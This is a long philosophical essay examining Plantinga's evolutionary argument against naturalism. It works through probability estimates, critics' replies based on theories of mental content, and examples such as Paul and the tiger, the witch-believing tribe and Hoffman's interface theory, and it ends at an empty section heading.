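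But whether running helps her depends on when the train leaves. Plantinga's critics find it natural to conclude that a belief is useful because it is true. To resist this conclusion, he must hold that a state could regularly send people to the station at the right time even if its content were about something else entirely.

### A thousand beliefs

Plantinga tries to estimate the probability that a creature's faculties are reliable. Since a belief's usefulness gives no reason to think it true rather than false, he puts the probability that any given belief is true at about one half. He then imagines a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs and counts its faculties as reliable only if at least three quarters of those beliefs are true.

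The number of true beliefs now behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. If C(1000, *k*) stands for the number of ways of choosing *k* beliefs out of 1,000, the probability that exactly *k* are true is C(1000, *k*) divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the probability that at least 750 are true, we add these up:

[C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

This agrees with Plantinga's statement that the probability is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. We would expect about 500 true beliefs, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 750 is nearly 16 standard deviations above that. The probability is so small mainly because there are so many beliefs. The probability that at least three quarters are true is 5 in 16 with four beliefs, about 2 per cent with 20, and about 3 in 10 million with 100.

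Real beliefs are not independent in this way. If the content of the forager's poison-tracking state is true at one mushroom, it will probably be true at the next, because the same law fixes the content both times. Plantinga allows for this and says that the probability of reliability cannot exceed one half even if the beliefs are as dependent on one another as possible. That is correct if the beliefs are either all true or all false, since the probability that they are all true is then one half.

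Other kinds of dependence allow a slightly higher figure. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that exactly 750 of the creature's 1,000 beliefs are true and a one-third chance that none are. If each belief is equally likely to be among the 750, it is true with probability 2/3 × 3/4, which is one half, as Plantinga requires. The creature's faculties are then reliable with probability two thirds. This is the highest possible figure, because with any higher one the average number of true beliefs would exceed 500. The correction barely weakens Plantinga's argument, which requires only that the probability is not high.

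If the 1,000 beliefs in Plantinga's calculation are independent, the probability that at least three quarters are *false* is also below 10⁻⁵⁸, and it is more than 99 per cent certain that between 45 and 55 per cent are true. Widespread error becomes a serious possibility only if beliefs tend to be false together. Someone who accepts all of Plantinga's figures should therefore deny that a well-adapted creature's beliefs would very likely be mostly true, but need not expect them to be mostly false.

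### Where the probabilities come from

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga’s Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, criticised an earlier version of the argument. One of their objections is that nobody has consistently stated the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Suppose we know only that the forager has some belief about the colour of a mushroom. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, "it is red" has a probability of one half, but if we divide them into red, brown and white, it has a probability of one third. So not knowing whether a belief is true does not by itself make the probability that it is true one half.

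Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that the figure of one half also begs the question. Suppose a predator is nearby half of the time, and a creature's belief that one is nearby is true on only half of the occasions when the creature has it. Bayes's theorem then implies that the creature is just as likely to form the belief when there is no predator as when there is one. Setting the probability at one half therefore assumes that the belief is no guide to whether a predator is nearby, which is what Plantinga was trying to prove. He could answer that he has argued for this by separating content from tracking, but then the calculation adds no support of its own, because it only restates that separation in numbers.

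Fitelson and Sober also question the inference that truth is irrelevant because selection acts on behaviour. Plantinga had quoted with approval a remark by the philosopher Patricia Churchland, which they take to mean that, among sets of beliefs that all produce adaptive behaviour, the true ones are no more likely to evolve than the false ones. This could be correct even if true beliefs are more likely to evolve overall. Similarly, a low barometer reading raises the probability of rain tomorrow, but it makes no further difference once we know that a storm is approaching. Truth may make adaptive behaviour more likely, and so make a set of beliefs more likely to evolve.

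Even if beliefs did not cause behaviour, true beliefs might still accompany useful behaviour. In some human populations, resistance to malaria is correlated with anaemia because the same gene causes both. Similarly, a neural property that causes both useful behaviour and the content of a belief might make useful behaviour correlate with true belief. The gene example does not establish that useful behaviour and true belief are correlated, but it shows that Plantinga cannot rule this out just by pointing out that selection acts on behaviour.

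Another objection is that selection can favour only variants that actually arise. Plantinga said that a creature that believed "that is a witch-tree" would behave as successfully as one that believed "that is a tree". Fitelson and Sober reply that zebras lack machine guns to use against lions because no ancestral zebra had one, not because machine guns would be less effective than running away. Witch-tree beliefs may never have been available to selection either. Marques Segundo adds that biologists would want a model in which creatures vary in reliability and each variant has its own advantages and disadvantages.

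These demands seem fair for the earlier version, in which believers in witch-trees compete with believers in trees. They have less force against the reply to Draper. In that reply, selection works on neural properties that actually arose, each with its own content, so Plantinga does not need a rival population with the same behaviour but different beliefs.

In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), a response to Fitelson and Sober, Plantinga admitted an error in what he called his preliminary argument, a separate argument that naturalism is probably false, but said that his main argument was unaffected. His best reply to objections about his probability estimates is that he can do without them. He had already said that, for someone who does not know where her faculties came from, the probability that they are reliable is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that she cannot determine it.

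Plantinga imagines a space traveller who finds something like a radio on a distant planet. It emits English sentences about things she knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. At first she believes them, but then she realises that she has no idea how the device came to exist or whether it has a purpose. She cannot say how likely it is to be accurate, and Plantinga concludes that she should stop believing it unless she learns more.

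Fitelson and Sober had argued that not knowing a probability does not generally require us to give up a belief. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, yet many reasonably accept both, because they have other evidence for relativity. The traveller has no other evidence about the radio. Whether we are in her position is disputed, but either way an inscrutable probability would give Plantinga only part of what he wanted, since it would mean that facts about selection do not establish tight coupling, but not that false belief is even as likely as true belief.

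### Reliability by subject

Fitelson and Sober also object to treating our faculties as either reliable or not. They would divide beliefs by subject and ask how reliable people are about each. They suggest that evolution could well have given us very reliable ways of forming beliefs about practical matters that affect survival, and less reliable ones for philosophy, theology and theoretical science. We could also doubt that 90 per cent of our beliefs are true without doubting that at least half are.

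They warn that a detailed description of our strengths and weaknesses may be improbable on any theory. If a theory makes each of 1,000 independent facts 99 per cent probable, the probability of all of them together is only about 1 in 23,000, but nobody would count this against the theory.

Plantinga accepts the division of beliefs by subject and has used it himself. His best reply is to repeat his argument for each subject. He holds that even for a belief as practical as one about an alligator in one's bath, the right behaviour does not determine the belief's content. If he is right, dividing beliefs by subject protects none of them from his argument. Otherwise the division matters, because people could have many true beliefs about food, predators and neighbours and still be mostly wrong about theology.

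### Creatures that act on their beliefs

Plantinga, drawing on creatures like the frog, writes that fleeing predators and finding food "do not require true belief, or even belief at all". Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, object that he conflates two claims. An organism may be able to survive without beliefs, but it does not follow that one that uses beliefs to direct its actions can survive when those beliefs are false.

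They argue that Plantinga has missed "adaptive path dependency". Most organisms, such as worms and fish, live well without flying, but most birds depend on their wings because their ancestors came to rely on flight. Similarly, once evolution has produced creatures that act on beliefs, we cannot infer from the success of bacteria whether those creatures could survive with false beliefs.

Boudry and Vlerick claim only that action-guiding beliefs should be at least roughly true in the situations that matter for survival. Evolution may favour quick methods that sacrifice some accuracy, or methods that make many harmless errors to avoid a few dangerous ones. The forager's state, which switches on at 45 edible mushrooms so that it misses only five poisonous ones, could be a method of the second kind.

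The frog is indeed no evidence about creatures that act on beliefs, but Plantinga's case did not depend on it. In his reply to Draper, seven years earlier, he had moved on from the frog to ask whether the survival of a population of creatures like us, which do have beliefs, made those beliefs likely to be true. He granted that their beliefs cause their behaviour by virtue of content. He argued that if the laws that fix content give false contents to useful neural states, those false contents will cause useful behaviour. The bather acts on a belief, so he is not an example of surviving without beliefs.

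Boudry and Vlerick give the example of an early human who believes that a mushroom is not poisonous. He will eat it whether or not he is right, but if he is wrong, it will poison him. Plantinga can reply by asking why the state that leads him to eat must have that content. If the state occurred only when he encountered harmless mushrooms, and its content was that the spirits had left them, he would eat safely while believing something false.

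The comparison with wings raises the same difficulty. A bird that depends on flight cannot have wings of just any shape, because badly shaped wings make it fly badly. A creature that depends on beliefs is in a similar position only if false contents make it act badly. Boudry and Vlerick think they would, because a state counts as the belief that a snake is dangerous, in their view, only if it disposes the creature to act accordingly. They accuse Plantinga of treating contents as arbitrary labels.

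## The reply that a belief's content depends on what it does

Plantinga's bather leaps away from an alligator while believing that he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. Many philosophers think the leap counts against saying he believes this. In their view, a state's content depends partly on what causes it, what it makes the creature do, or what such states did for the creature's ancestors. If they are right, we can't describe a creature's successful behaviour and then attribute whatever false beliefs we like to it.

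### Swapped labels on a calculator

Plantinga claims that a belief would have the same effects if its content were different. He supports this by comparing the content to a ball's having been a birthday present. The ball breaks a window because of its weight and speed, and it would still have broken the window if it had not been a present.

Boudry and Vlerick object that we cannot exchange one content for another in this way. Suppose Plantinga swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator and announces that it still works although the keys now have different meanings. The keys' meanings have not changed, because a key represents three through its connections to the circuits, which process a press of it as a three. The label only shows the user which number the key represents, and after the swap it is wrong, as she will discover when she enters 3 + 3 and gets 8.

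In *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, Plantinga partly answers this by arguing that we can reason about what would follow even from something impossible, such as 2 being greater than 3. He could then ask what a belief would do if its content were different, even if its content could not have been different. Boudry and Vlerick doubt that such reasoning can tell us which property of a belief is responsible for its effects.

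The calculator example answers the comparison with the ball well, but it does not show that beliefs are likely to have true contents. A calculator also has makers and users who decide what its keys stand for. Plantinga says that a thermometer's state has content only relative to a scheme of interpretation. If nobody designed the brain, its states must get their contents some other way, and philosophers replying to Plantinga have given at least four accounts of how they do.

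### The walk south for water

Law, in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, gives the example of a thirsty man in a dry region. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a state, combined only with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south, it is quite likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south.
2. The only water within reach is five miles south, so the man will survive only if he walks there.
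3. If he survives, the belief that sent him there is therefore quite likely to have been true.

Law thinks we can know the first premise just by reflecting on what it is to believe something. He does not claim that behaviour settles a belief's content by itself, and he invents a scoring system to show how it could affect content without settling it. A state has a certain content if it scores at least 30 points. It gains 20 points for property A, 15 for B and 20 for C, and loses 12 for D. A rival content has the same threshold, but a state gains 20 points towards it for D, 15 for E and 20 for F, and loses 12 for A.

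A state with only A and B scores 35 for the first content and −12 for its rival, so it has the first. If it also had D, E and F, the scores would be 23 and 43, and it would have the rival instead. No single property is necessary for having the first content. A, C, D and F are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain situations, while B and E are other kinds of property. If the behaviour that goes with A and C helps a creature survive and the behaviour that goes with D and F harms it, selection will tend to favour the first content.

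Law's conclusion is about beliefs, since his premise concerns states that combine with desires. He concludes that false belief is unlikely, not impossible. The man's belief could have some other content, but several of the most likely alternatives would also be true. If he has no concept of miles or south, he may believe only that there is water "thataway".

Law's argument does not require content to affect behaviour. The philosopher William Ramsey argued that creatures find food and avoid predators because accurate beliefs guide them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Plantinga replied mainly that Ramsey had paid too little attention to whether beliefs, for a naturalist, can cause anything by virtue of their content. This reply does not answer Law. If the states that send thirsty people south are usually beliefs that there is water to the south, then selection for those states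 where the water is to the south will also preserve true beliefs, even if their content has no effect. Law adds that the same would hold if beliefs were states of an immaterial soul.

Law suggests the conceptual link only tentatively. He accepts that there may be no such link, and that Plantinga could revive his argument by showing that naturalism makes one unlikely. The first premise also takes the man's desire for granted. A man who wanted to avoid water, and believed there was none to the south, might also walk south, so we also need an account of what makes a state a desire for water. Law could extend his proposal to desires, perhaps by letting a state count more strongly as a desire for water if it goes away when the man drinks.

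### Content from causes

Evan Fales, whose argument Lemos quotes in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (2003), looks to the causes of a belief instead of its effects. His main premise is that a mental representation gets its content by being caused in the right way by something in the environment. A state represents heat, for example, if and only if heat causes it in the right way. He adds that such causes connect our brain structures with the world, and concludes that our representations will generally be true.

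Fales presents the premise as a conceptual truth, so he would say that certain errors are impossible. For example, no creature could have a state that represented heat if only cold had ever caused it. The premise covers subpersonal representations as well as beliefs, and it fits the simplest ones best, such as a state of the skin's temperature system. It is less informative about a belief like Anna's that the bus leaves at nine, whose content has several parts and which she may have got from a timetable.

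Plantinga replied that a tree could cause him to have a false belief about it, since he might mistake a beech for an elm. He is right that the cause of a belief may settle what the belief is about without settling whether it is true. But his idea of an elm must have got its content from somewhere. If that content came from elms, then he, or the people he learned the word from, must have had some dealings with elms. His example shows that causal theories allow mistakes, not that they allow someone to be mistaken about nearly everything. They still leave room for a good deal of error, since a person who got the idea of an elm from one correct encounter could misapply it to hundreds of beeches.

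Causal theories also risk making error too hard. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, describe the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised. A frog goes into a certain neural state when a fly passes and also when someone shoots a small pellet past it. We want to say that the state means "fly" and that the frog is mistaken about the pellet. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one seems to mean "fly or pellet", and the frog is never mistaken.

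The forager from earlier has the same problem. If her state means "poisonous", it is right 68 per cent of the times it switches on. If it means "poisonous, or edible but similar to the poisonous ones", it is right every time, although nothing about the forager or the mushrooms has changed. When we guarantee truth by widening the content in this way, we learn very little about how well she can tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.

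### Content from biological function

Some philosophers avoid this result by appealing to what a state is for. On Ruth Millikan's theory, roughly, a kind of state survived because it helped the creature's ancestors on certain past occasions, and its content is the condition that had to hold on those occasions for its effects to be useful. Swallowing pellets never helped frogs, so the frog's state means something like "food", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

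The argument against Plantinga is that selection preserved certain kinds of belief because of how they guided behaviour, and that the content of each kind is the condition that made this guidance useful. If so, beliefs of each inherited kind must have been true on at least some of the occasions that explain that kind's survival. On this theory, the forager's state is about poison because it was useful for avoiding poison, and there is no reason to include spirits in its content.

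This reply rules out a state that was useful and always false, but not one that is usually false. Suppose the forager's state switches on for all 100 poisonous mushrooms and for 500 of the edible ones. If poison is deadly and other food is plentiful, selection may still preserve the state. Its content would be "poisonous", and it would be true on 100 of 600 occasions.

Lemos discusses birds of this kind, which believe that there is danger whenever they hear anything but birdsong. They have many false beliefs but survive as long as they get enough quiet to eat and mate. He answers that a mutant with fewer false alarms would have more time to feed and would leave more offspring. That is plausible if the mutant detects real danger just as well, but selection might not favour a mutant that sometimes missed a hawk. Lemos also argues that our faculties cannot be like those of the birds, since we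 do know things. This assumes what he needs to show to someone who doubts that we know things.

Roche and Sober show that selection can favour false beliefs even when being right about the question at hand is always an advantage. They compare two frogs. The first can believe only that an object is "fly or pellet" or that it is "neither". It is never wrong, and it eats any fly or pellet that comes along. The second tries to tell flies from pellets and eats only what it believes is a fly, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

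In one of their examples, a fly is present one eighth of the time, a pellet five eighths of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Eating a fly is worth 2 units and eating a pellet costs 80. Suppose that the second frog mistakes flies for pellets, and pellets for flies, nine times in ten. The average results of their eating are then:

- for the frog that is never wrong, (1/8 × 2) − (5/8 × 80) = −49.75
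- for the frog that makes mistakes, 0.1 × (1/8 × 2) − 0.9 × (5/8 × 80) = −44.975

Both do badly, but the second does better because it refuses one pellet in ten. Only about a third of its beliefs are true, and most of those are beliefs that neither a fly nor a pellet is there. Roche and Sober do not claim that such a confused frog could exist, and a causal theorist would question their description. Pellets set off its "fly" state 45 times as often as flies do, so on a simple causal theory the state might well mean "pellet". On Law's account it could still mean "fly", because it makes the frog eat. The accounts can therefore differ on which beliefs an animal has, as well as on how many are true.

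Function-based theories have faced several objections. Fodor used the disjunction problem against some early versions, and Roche and Sober add the problem of distance. A fly causes a pattern of light on the frog's retina, which causes the neural state, and defenders of these theories have to explain why the state is about the fly and not the pattern. Law notes that Plantinga, in "Content and Natural Selection", also attacks Dretske's theory and functionalism, on which a belief's content depends entirely on its causes and effects. Law's own argument does not depend on either theory.

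These objections cast doubt on whether anyone has yet found the right theory of content, but they support Plantinga much less in the case of mangoes and spirits. The rival contents in Fodor's problem are "fly", "food", "dark moving thing" and "fly or pellet", which all concern what is in front of the frog. Choosing between such contents could change a truth ratio from 68 to 100 per cent, as it did for the forager, but would not reduce it to zero.

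Function-based theories apply most easily to inherited subpersonal states like the frog's. Natural selection cannot have preserved the belief that the bus leaves at nine, because buses are too recent. Defenders of these theories have to say that evolution gave us general methods of forming beliefs, and that new beliefs get their contents from the functions of those methods. This is easier to accept for beliefs about food and places than for beliefs about the origin of the universe, where it is hard to say what useful effect a belief's truth would explain.

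### Charity in interpretation

Davidson's interpreter can work out what a speaker means and believes only if she assumes that the speaker is right about most obvious matters, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Against Plantinga, the argument would run:

1. A person's beliefs are those that the best interpretation of her speech and behaviour ascribes to her.
2. An interpretation on which she was wrong about most things would leave no reason to think that her beliefs were about those things, so it would not be the best.
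3. Nobody's beliefs are therefore mostly false.

Davidson holds that wholesale error is impossible, but his argument concerns the beliefs of people who speak and implies nothing about states such as the registration of disparity. Dennett begins by assuming that a creature mostly believes what it ought to believe in its situation, but he allows more exceptions than Davidson does. Boudry and Vlerick quote McKay and Dennett (2009), who say that although survival is the only hard currency of selection, "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

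An interpreter who cared only about avoiding error would be too charitable, and would say that the frog believes "fly or pellet". Roche and Sober recommend the Akaike Information Criterion, which statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new observations. A model scores better for fitting the data and worse for each adjustable parameter. A simple hypothesis on which a creature sometimes makes mistakes can therefore score better than a complicated one on which the creature is always right. Davidson could accept this, since he allowed for mistakes against a background of true belief.

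The first premise is more doubtful. Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations will say that an interpreter can misidentify them, even with the best possible evidence. On that view, we may have to assume that people are mostly right in order to find out what they believe, but it does not follow that they are.

### North and south exchanged

An invented case shows what the four accounts have in common. Ravi is thirsty, and there is a well to the south. He swaps "north" and "south" in every perception, belief and plan, and behaves exactly as he would have otherwise.

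| Stage | An ordinary walker | Ravi |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the well | "The well is south" | "The well is north" |
| Planning | "I'll go south" | "I'll go north" |
| Walking | Goes south | Goes south |

Ravi reaches the well because two reversals cancel out, one between the world and his beliefs and the other between his plans and his legs. With only one reversal, he would walk north and stay thirsty. When a stranger asks the way, he correctly says "south" and points south, so we would also have to assume that he takes the English word "south" to mean north.

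We could say that Ravi is wrong about every direction and that his errors always happen to cancel out. Or we could say that the inner state we have been writing as "north" is his way of thinking about south, and he is not wrong at all. All four accounts support the second description. The state makes him walk south when he wants something in the south, things in the south cause it, and if he inherited it, it helped his ancestors because it guided them south. An interpreter would find that the second description makes him right about almost everything and leaves no coincidences to explain.

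He is like a calculator on which someone has swapped 3 and 4 on both the keys and the display. It still does arithmetic correctly, but in unfamiliar numerals. Boudry and Vlerick mention an agent with a reversed internal compass as a contrived exception to Law's conclusion. But if the reversal extends to everything the agent thinks and does, the agent's beliefs are true, so it is not an exception. The same is true of Cross's creature, which hides whenever it is in a state that supposedly means no predator is near.

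Suppose instead that the swap is incomplete and leaves out Ravi's belief that it gets colder toward the north. One hot summer he decides to go somewhere cooler, plans to go "north", and walks south, where it is even hotter. His behaviour shows that he now has a false belief about where it is colder.

Plantinga could insist that Ravi is wrong about every direction, if he thinks that laws give neural states their contents regardless of how people use those states. The example does not refute him, but he would have to accept that someone who reads every map correctly and sends every stranger the right way might have no true beliefs about direction.

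### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga's best-known case comes from *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), and he quotes it again in *Evolution versus Naturalism*. Paul, a prehistoric man, runs from a tiger, and Plantinga offers several explanations. Paul may want to be eaten but think this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for a better one. He may think the tiger is a large, friendly cat and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away. Or he may think the tiger is an illusion and have resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it, to keep his weight down. Plantinga argues that many combinations of belief and desire would produce the same behaviour, and that the beliefs in many of them are false.

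None of the four accounts rules out every one of these stories. A causal theorist can say that Paul's belief is about a tiger, but Paul could still be mistaken about what the tiger is like. On Law's premise, what a state is likely to mean depends on the desire that accompanies it. If Paul wants to pet the tiger, then a state that makes him run for that reason is probably the belief that running is the way to pet it. On a function-based theory, an inherited state that makes people flee from tigers means "danger", but the theory doesn't rule out Paul acquiring an odd belief of his own.

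The accounts are more convincing if we ask what makes Paul's desire a desire to pet the tiger. The blog post *Plantinga Against Naturalism* (2009) suggests that someone translating Paul's language might decide that his phrase for petting a tiger meant escaping from it. That translation would fail if Paul used the same verb for stroking his dog. We could then say that he wants to pet the tiger and has a strange belief about how to do it, but only because we had correctly understood what he said about the dog. If he were equally strange about dogs, food and everything else, we would have no reason to translate the verb as "pet".

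McNabb (2015), in *Defeating Naturalism*, considers a biological objection, that a man who wanted to pet a tiger would not have the surge of adrenaline he needs to outrun it. He replies that selection could have connected adrenaline to different emotions. That may be so, but a state that tigers cause, that sets Paul's heart racing and that makes him run looks very much like fear. The more McNabb changes the effects of the desire, the less reason we have to call it a desire to pet the tiger. Paul is therefore believable as a man with one or two false beliefs about tigers. He is not a good model for a creature whose beliefs are nearly all false. (Whether he could go on surviving as his goals changed is a separate objection.)

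### A tribe that sees witches everywhere

In his replies to critics in *Naturalism Defeated?* (2002), Plantinga used a better example, of creatures who believe that everything is a witch. Where we would think that an apple tree is blooming, they think that an apple-tree witch is blooming. Since there are no witches, all such beliefs are false, but the creatures pick apples and avoid tigers as successfully as we do.

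Lemos quotes a version about a tribe who believe that God created everything except himself. They refer to things only by descriptions such as "the tiger creature approaching me", where "creature" means something God created. Plantinga assumes that these descriptions work as Bertrand Russell thought. "The tiger creature approaching me is dangerous" then means:

There is exactly one thing that is a tiger, that God created and that is approaching me, and it is dangerous.

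If there is no God, nothing fits the description, so every sentence of this form is false, whatever it says about the tiger. But the tribe still ascribe danger to tigers and fruit to apple trees, which is all they need to act well.

A false element shared by every belief does no harm because action depends on the differences between things. A map that overstates every height by 100 metres is wrong about every height, but walkers can still use it to find the gentlest slope. In the same way, adding "witch" to both "tiger" and "apple tree" leaves the difference between them intact.

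We would be right to treat the tribe like Ravi and translate "witch" as "thing" if the word did nothing except accompany every noun. But suppose they tell stories about how the witches came into being, wonder whether a spell could destroy them all, and argue with a neighbouring tribe who think that trees are only trees. Then they mean something by "witch" that they would not mean by "thing", and what they mean is false. Similarly, a person who says that God created the tree in her garden means more than that it exists, and an atheist who understands her disagrees with her. If the atheist is right, translating her words differently will not make her belief true.

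Fodor objected that anyone who believes that an apple-tree witch is blooming presumably also believes that it is an apple tree and that it is blooming. Those beliefs would be true, and they would explain why the creature succeeds. Plantinga replied that his creatures form only beliefs of the form "that P-witch has Q" and that, like us, they need not believe everything that obviously follows from their beliefs.

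The creature's truth ratio for beliefs about the tree depends on how those beliefs are counted. If it has only one, the ratio is zero. If it has Fodor's three, that the thing is an apple tree, that it is a witch and that it is blooming, the ratio is two thirds. Plantinga can stipulate that there is only one, but the creatures must still be able to notice what different trees have in common. Suppose one of them learns to bring a basket to anything that bears fruit. Some state in it must respond to fruit, whether on an apple-tree witch or a pear-tree witch. If that state combines freely with the creature's other beliefs, it meets Stich's test of integration and is plausibly a true belief. Otherwise, it is an accurate subpersonal representation in a creature whose beliefs are all false.

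The witch case is therefore a strong objection to the claim that wholesale error is impossible, but it gives less reason to think such error likely. The tribe's many false beliefs all come from a single mistake, without which they would be true. Lemos admits that we could get on well with many false beliefs, but he doubts that our early ancestors had beliefs like the tribe's. They probably thought "that's dangerous" or "that's food", and calling something "that" implies nothing about who created it.

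McNabb uses the same device against Law. His thirsty nomad thinks that a jealous demigod cursed mankind so that people's mouths shrivel, and that a kinder one provided a magic potion that flows out of the ground. The nomad goes to the right place and drinks, but his beliefs are about a potion that does not exist. McNabb stipulates that the nomad believes "magic potion is over there" without also believing that something is over there, so McNabb's reply depends on Plantinga's answer to Fodor. Law could also say that the nomad's word for the potion refers to water, and that the nomad has odd beliefs about water.

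McNabb's second reply concedes more. He allows that survival may require some true beliefs about things like where water is, and he restricts the argument to metaphysical beliefs, including beliefs about free will, morality, God and naturalism. Selection could have produced either belief or disbelief in God, he argues, so we cannot tell whether our faculties are reliable on such questions. If this argument succeeded, it would still be a problem for naturalists, since naturalism is a metaphysical belief. But it no longer threatens everyday beliefs, and it does not show that most of a person's beliefs could easily be false.

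Boudry and Vlerick reply to arguments of this kind that people have ways of correcting their intuitions. The theory of evolution, for example, rests on generations of work with instruments, mathematics and criticism from other scientists, and it contradicts the intuitive idea that each species has a fixed essence. McNabb thinks this misses the point, because people interpret all their evidence through intuitions and values that natural selection gave them.

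His answer seems too sweeping for beliefs that affect what we should observe, because observation can contradict even a very natural belief. It is more plausible for errors like the tribe's. Someone who expects the apple-tree witch to bloom in May makes the same prediction as someone who expects an apple tree to, so watching the tree will not prove either of them wrong.

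## The reply that one belief serves many purposes

Paul escapes from the tiger because a false belief and an odd desire happen to make him run in the right direction. But he also needs beliefs about tigers when he hunts, chooses where to sleep and teaches his children what to fear. Evan Fales and other critics of Plantinga argue that a false belief that helps on one occasion will probably do harm on others, because people combine the same belief with different goals and other beliefs.

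Lemos quotes Fales's story of Freddy, who is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft. He nearly steps on a puff adder. Because he also believes that a blow from something light and soft will kill an adder, he drops the rock on it and survives. He then meets an angry warthog. He believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs, so he climbs on the rock and dances as the warthog charges. His false belief about adders made up for his false belief about the rock when he met the adder, but it doesn't when he meets the warthog.

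A single mistake can require many corrections. In an invented case, a boar is standing in the reeds to the left of a path, and Ines believes it is on the right. Whatever she wants to do about the boar, she will do the wrong thing unless she makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

| What Ines wants | What she has to do | A second mistake that would make her do it |
|---|---|---|
| To get close to the boar | Go left | Boars follow anyone who walks away from them |
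| To keep away from it | Go right | Boars retreat from anyone who walks straight at them |
| To spear it | Throw left | Her spear will curve round to the other side of the path |
| To warn her brother | Shout "left" | Her brother confuses left and right |

If she knew where the boar was, she would need none of these extra beliefs. If she had an independent one in ten chance of holding each, her chance of holding all four would be one in 10,000. These beliefs would also affect other things she does. Because she thinks her spear curves, she will miss a deer even when she knows where it is. When she has a new goal, such as finding a safe place to put down her baby, none of the four will help, and she will lay the baby in the reeds.

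A single mistake could replace all four if it reversed left and right in everything she thought and did. She would then be like Ravi with north and south, and we would have good reason to say that her beliefs were true after all.

Graber and Golemon (2019), in *Plantinga Redux*, quote Fales's general version of the argument. Fales says that a creature that starts from true beliefs can rely on general rules of inference and expect its actions to turn out well. If it starts from false beliefs, the truth of its conclusions is "random", so no general rules could reliably lead it to successful action. Graber and Golemon think evolution is therefore very unlikely to produce creatures that are wrong about nearly everything, though it could still produce creatures that are wrong in particular areas.

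"Random" is too strong, because someone who thinks that a 19-metre tree is 20 metres tall will infer many things that are slightly wrong, but few of them will hurt her. Plantinga's tribe, who call everything a "creature", are a harder case, and he introduced them in reply to this argument. They don't need a second mistake to make them run from a tiger. Errors like Ines's, which get the differences between things wrong, cause trouble when a belief is used for many purposes, but an error that applies equally to everything can survive any number of uses.

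### Maps and the cost of brains

William Ramsey makes a similar case. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares the accurate beliefs that guide animals to "maps by which [to] steer", which show where things are, how they are moving and what they are like.

A map is a good comparison because a traveller can use it for journeys the mapmaker never had in mind. A map of ten places gives directions for 45 pairs of places. If the mapmaker puts one place in the wrong position, the directions between it and the other nine will be wrong, and a traveller would need a separate correction for each.

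Fales also argues, in Boudry and Vlerick's summary, that brains use so many resources that they are unlikely to have evolved without bringing some benefit. This alone shows only that having beliefs was useful, which Plantinga can accept. But a frog can catch flies with indicators alone, and a brain that formed beliefs just to set off fixed responses would use more resources to do the same thing. Beliefs seem worth those extra resources mainly if an animal can use each of them for several purposes, which is also when a mistake like Ines's does the most damage.

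### Perception as a computer desktop

The psychologist Donald Hoffman draws nearly the opposite conclusion from evolution. In his interface theory of perception, he compares what we see to a computer desktop. The icons for two files may sit in the same folder on the screen while the files are in different parts of the hard drive. The desktop is useful because it hides such details. Hoffman thinks that perception hides reality in the same way, and that even space and time may belong only to our interface. If he is right, anyone who believes that the world is roughly as it looks has many false beliefs, even if her senses guide her well.

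*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, supports the theory with a mathematical model. In the model, an animal has to choose between sensory signals, each of which could have several causes. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable cause of each signal and picks the signal whose most probable cause would benefit it most. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the benefits of all the possible causes of each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

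In their example, an animal chooses between two signals that come from three kinds of food. Their probabilities are equivalent to the following numbers of items in a batch of 28:

| Food | Benefit of eating it | Items giving signal 1 | Items giving signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Fair | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average benefit | | 5 | 6.6 |

Signal 1 most probably comes from fair food and signal 2 from plain food, so the Truth animal chooses signal 1 and gains 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2 and gains 6.6, because signal 2 comes from rich food more often than signal 1 does. If the two compete, the Fitness-only animal should drive the Truth animal to extinction.

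Prakash and colleagues then state a general theorem. If there are *n* possible signals, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, across all possible benefits and probabilities, is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is about 78 per cent for ten signals and 98 per cent for 100. Fitness-only always picks the signal with the highest average benefit, so Truth can match it only by making the same choice. To estimate how often this happens, they count the possible pairs of choices as if all were equally likely. But the two strategies use the same benefits and probabilities, so they may well agree more often than this count implies.

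Even if the theorem's figure is right, the names of the strategies are misleading. The Fitness-only animal relies on the real probabilities of the three foods. A person who believed that signal 2 came from rich food three times in 15 would hold a true belief and make the same choice as the Fitness-only animal. The Truth animal loses because it ignores everything except the most probable cause. Prakash and colleagues would not accept this reading. In their framework both animals make inferences about the world, but they adopted it only to compare the two strategies. They think that real perception makes inferences within its own interface.

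They also consider the objection that an animal's needs change, and reply that at any given moment both strategies face the same benefits, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. But the model holds the relation between signals and the world fixed, so it cannot show what signals would evolve in animals that had to use them for several purposes.

### Frogs with several needs

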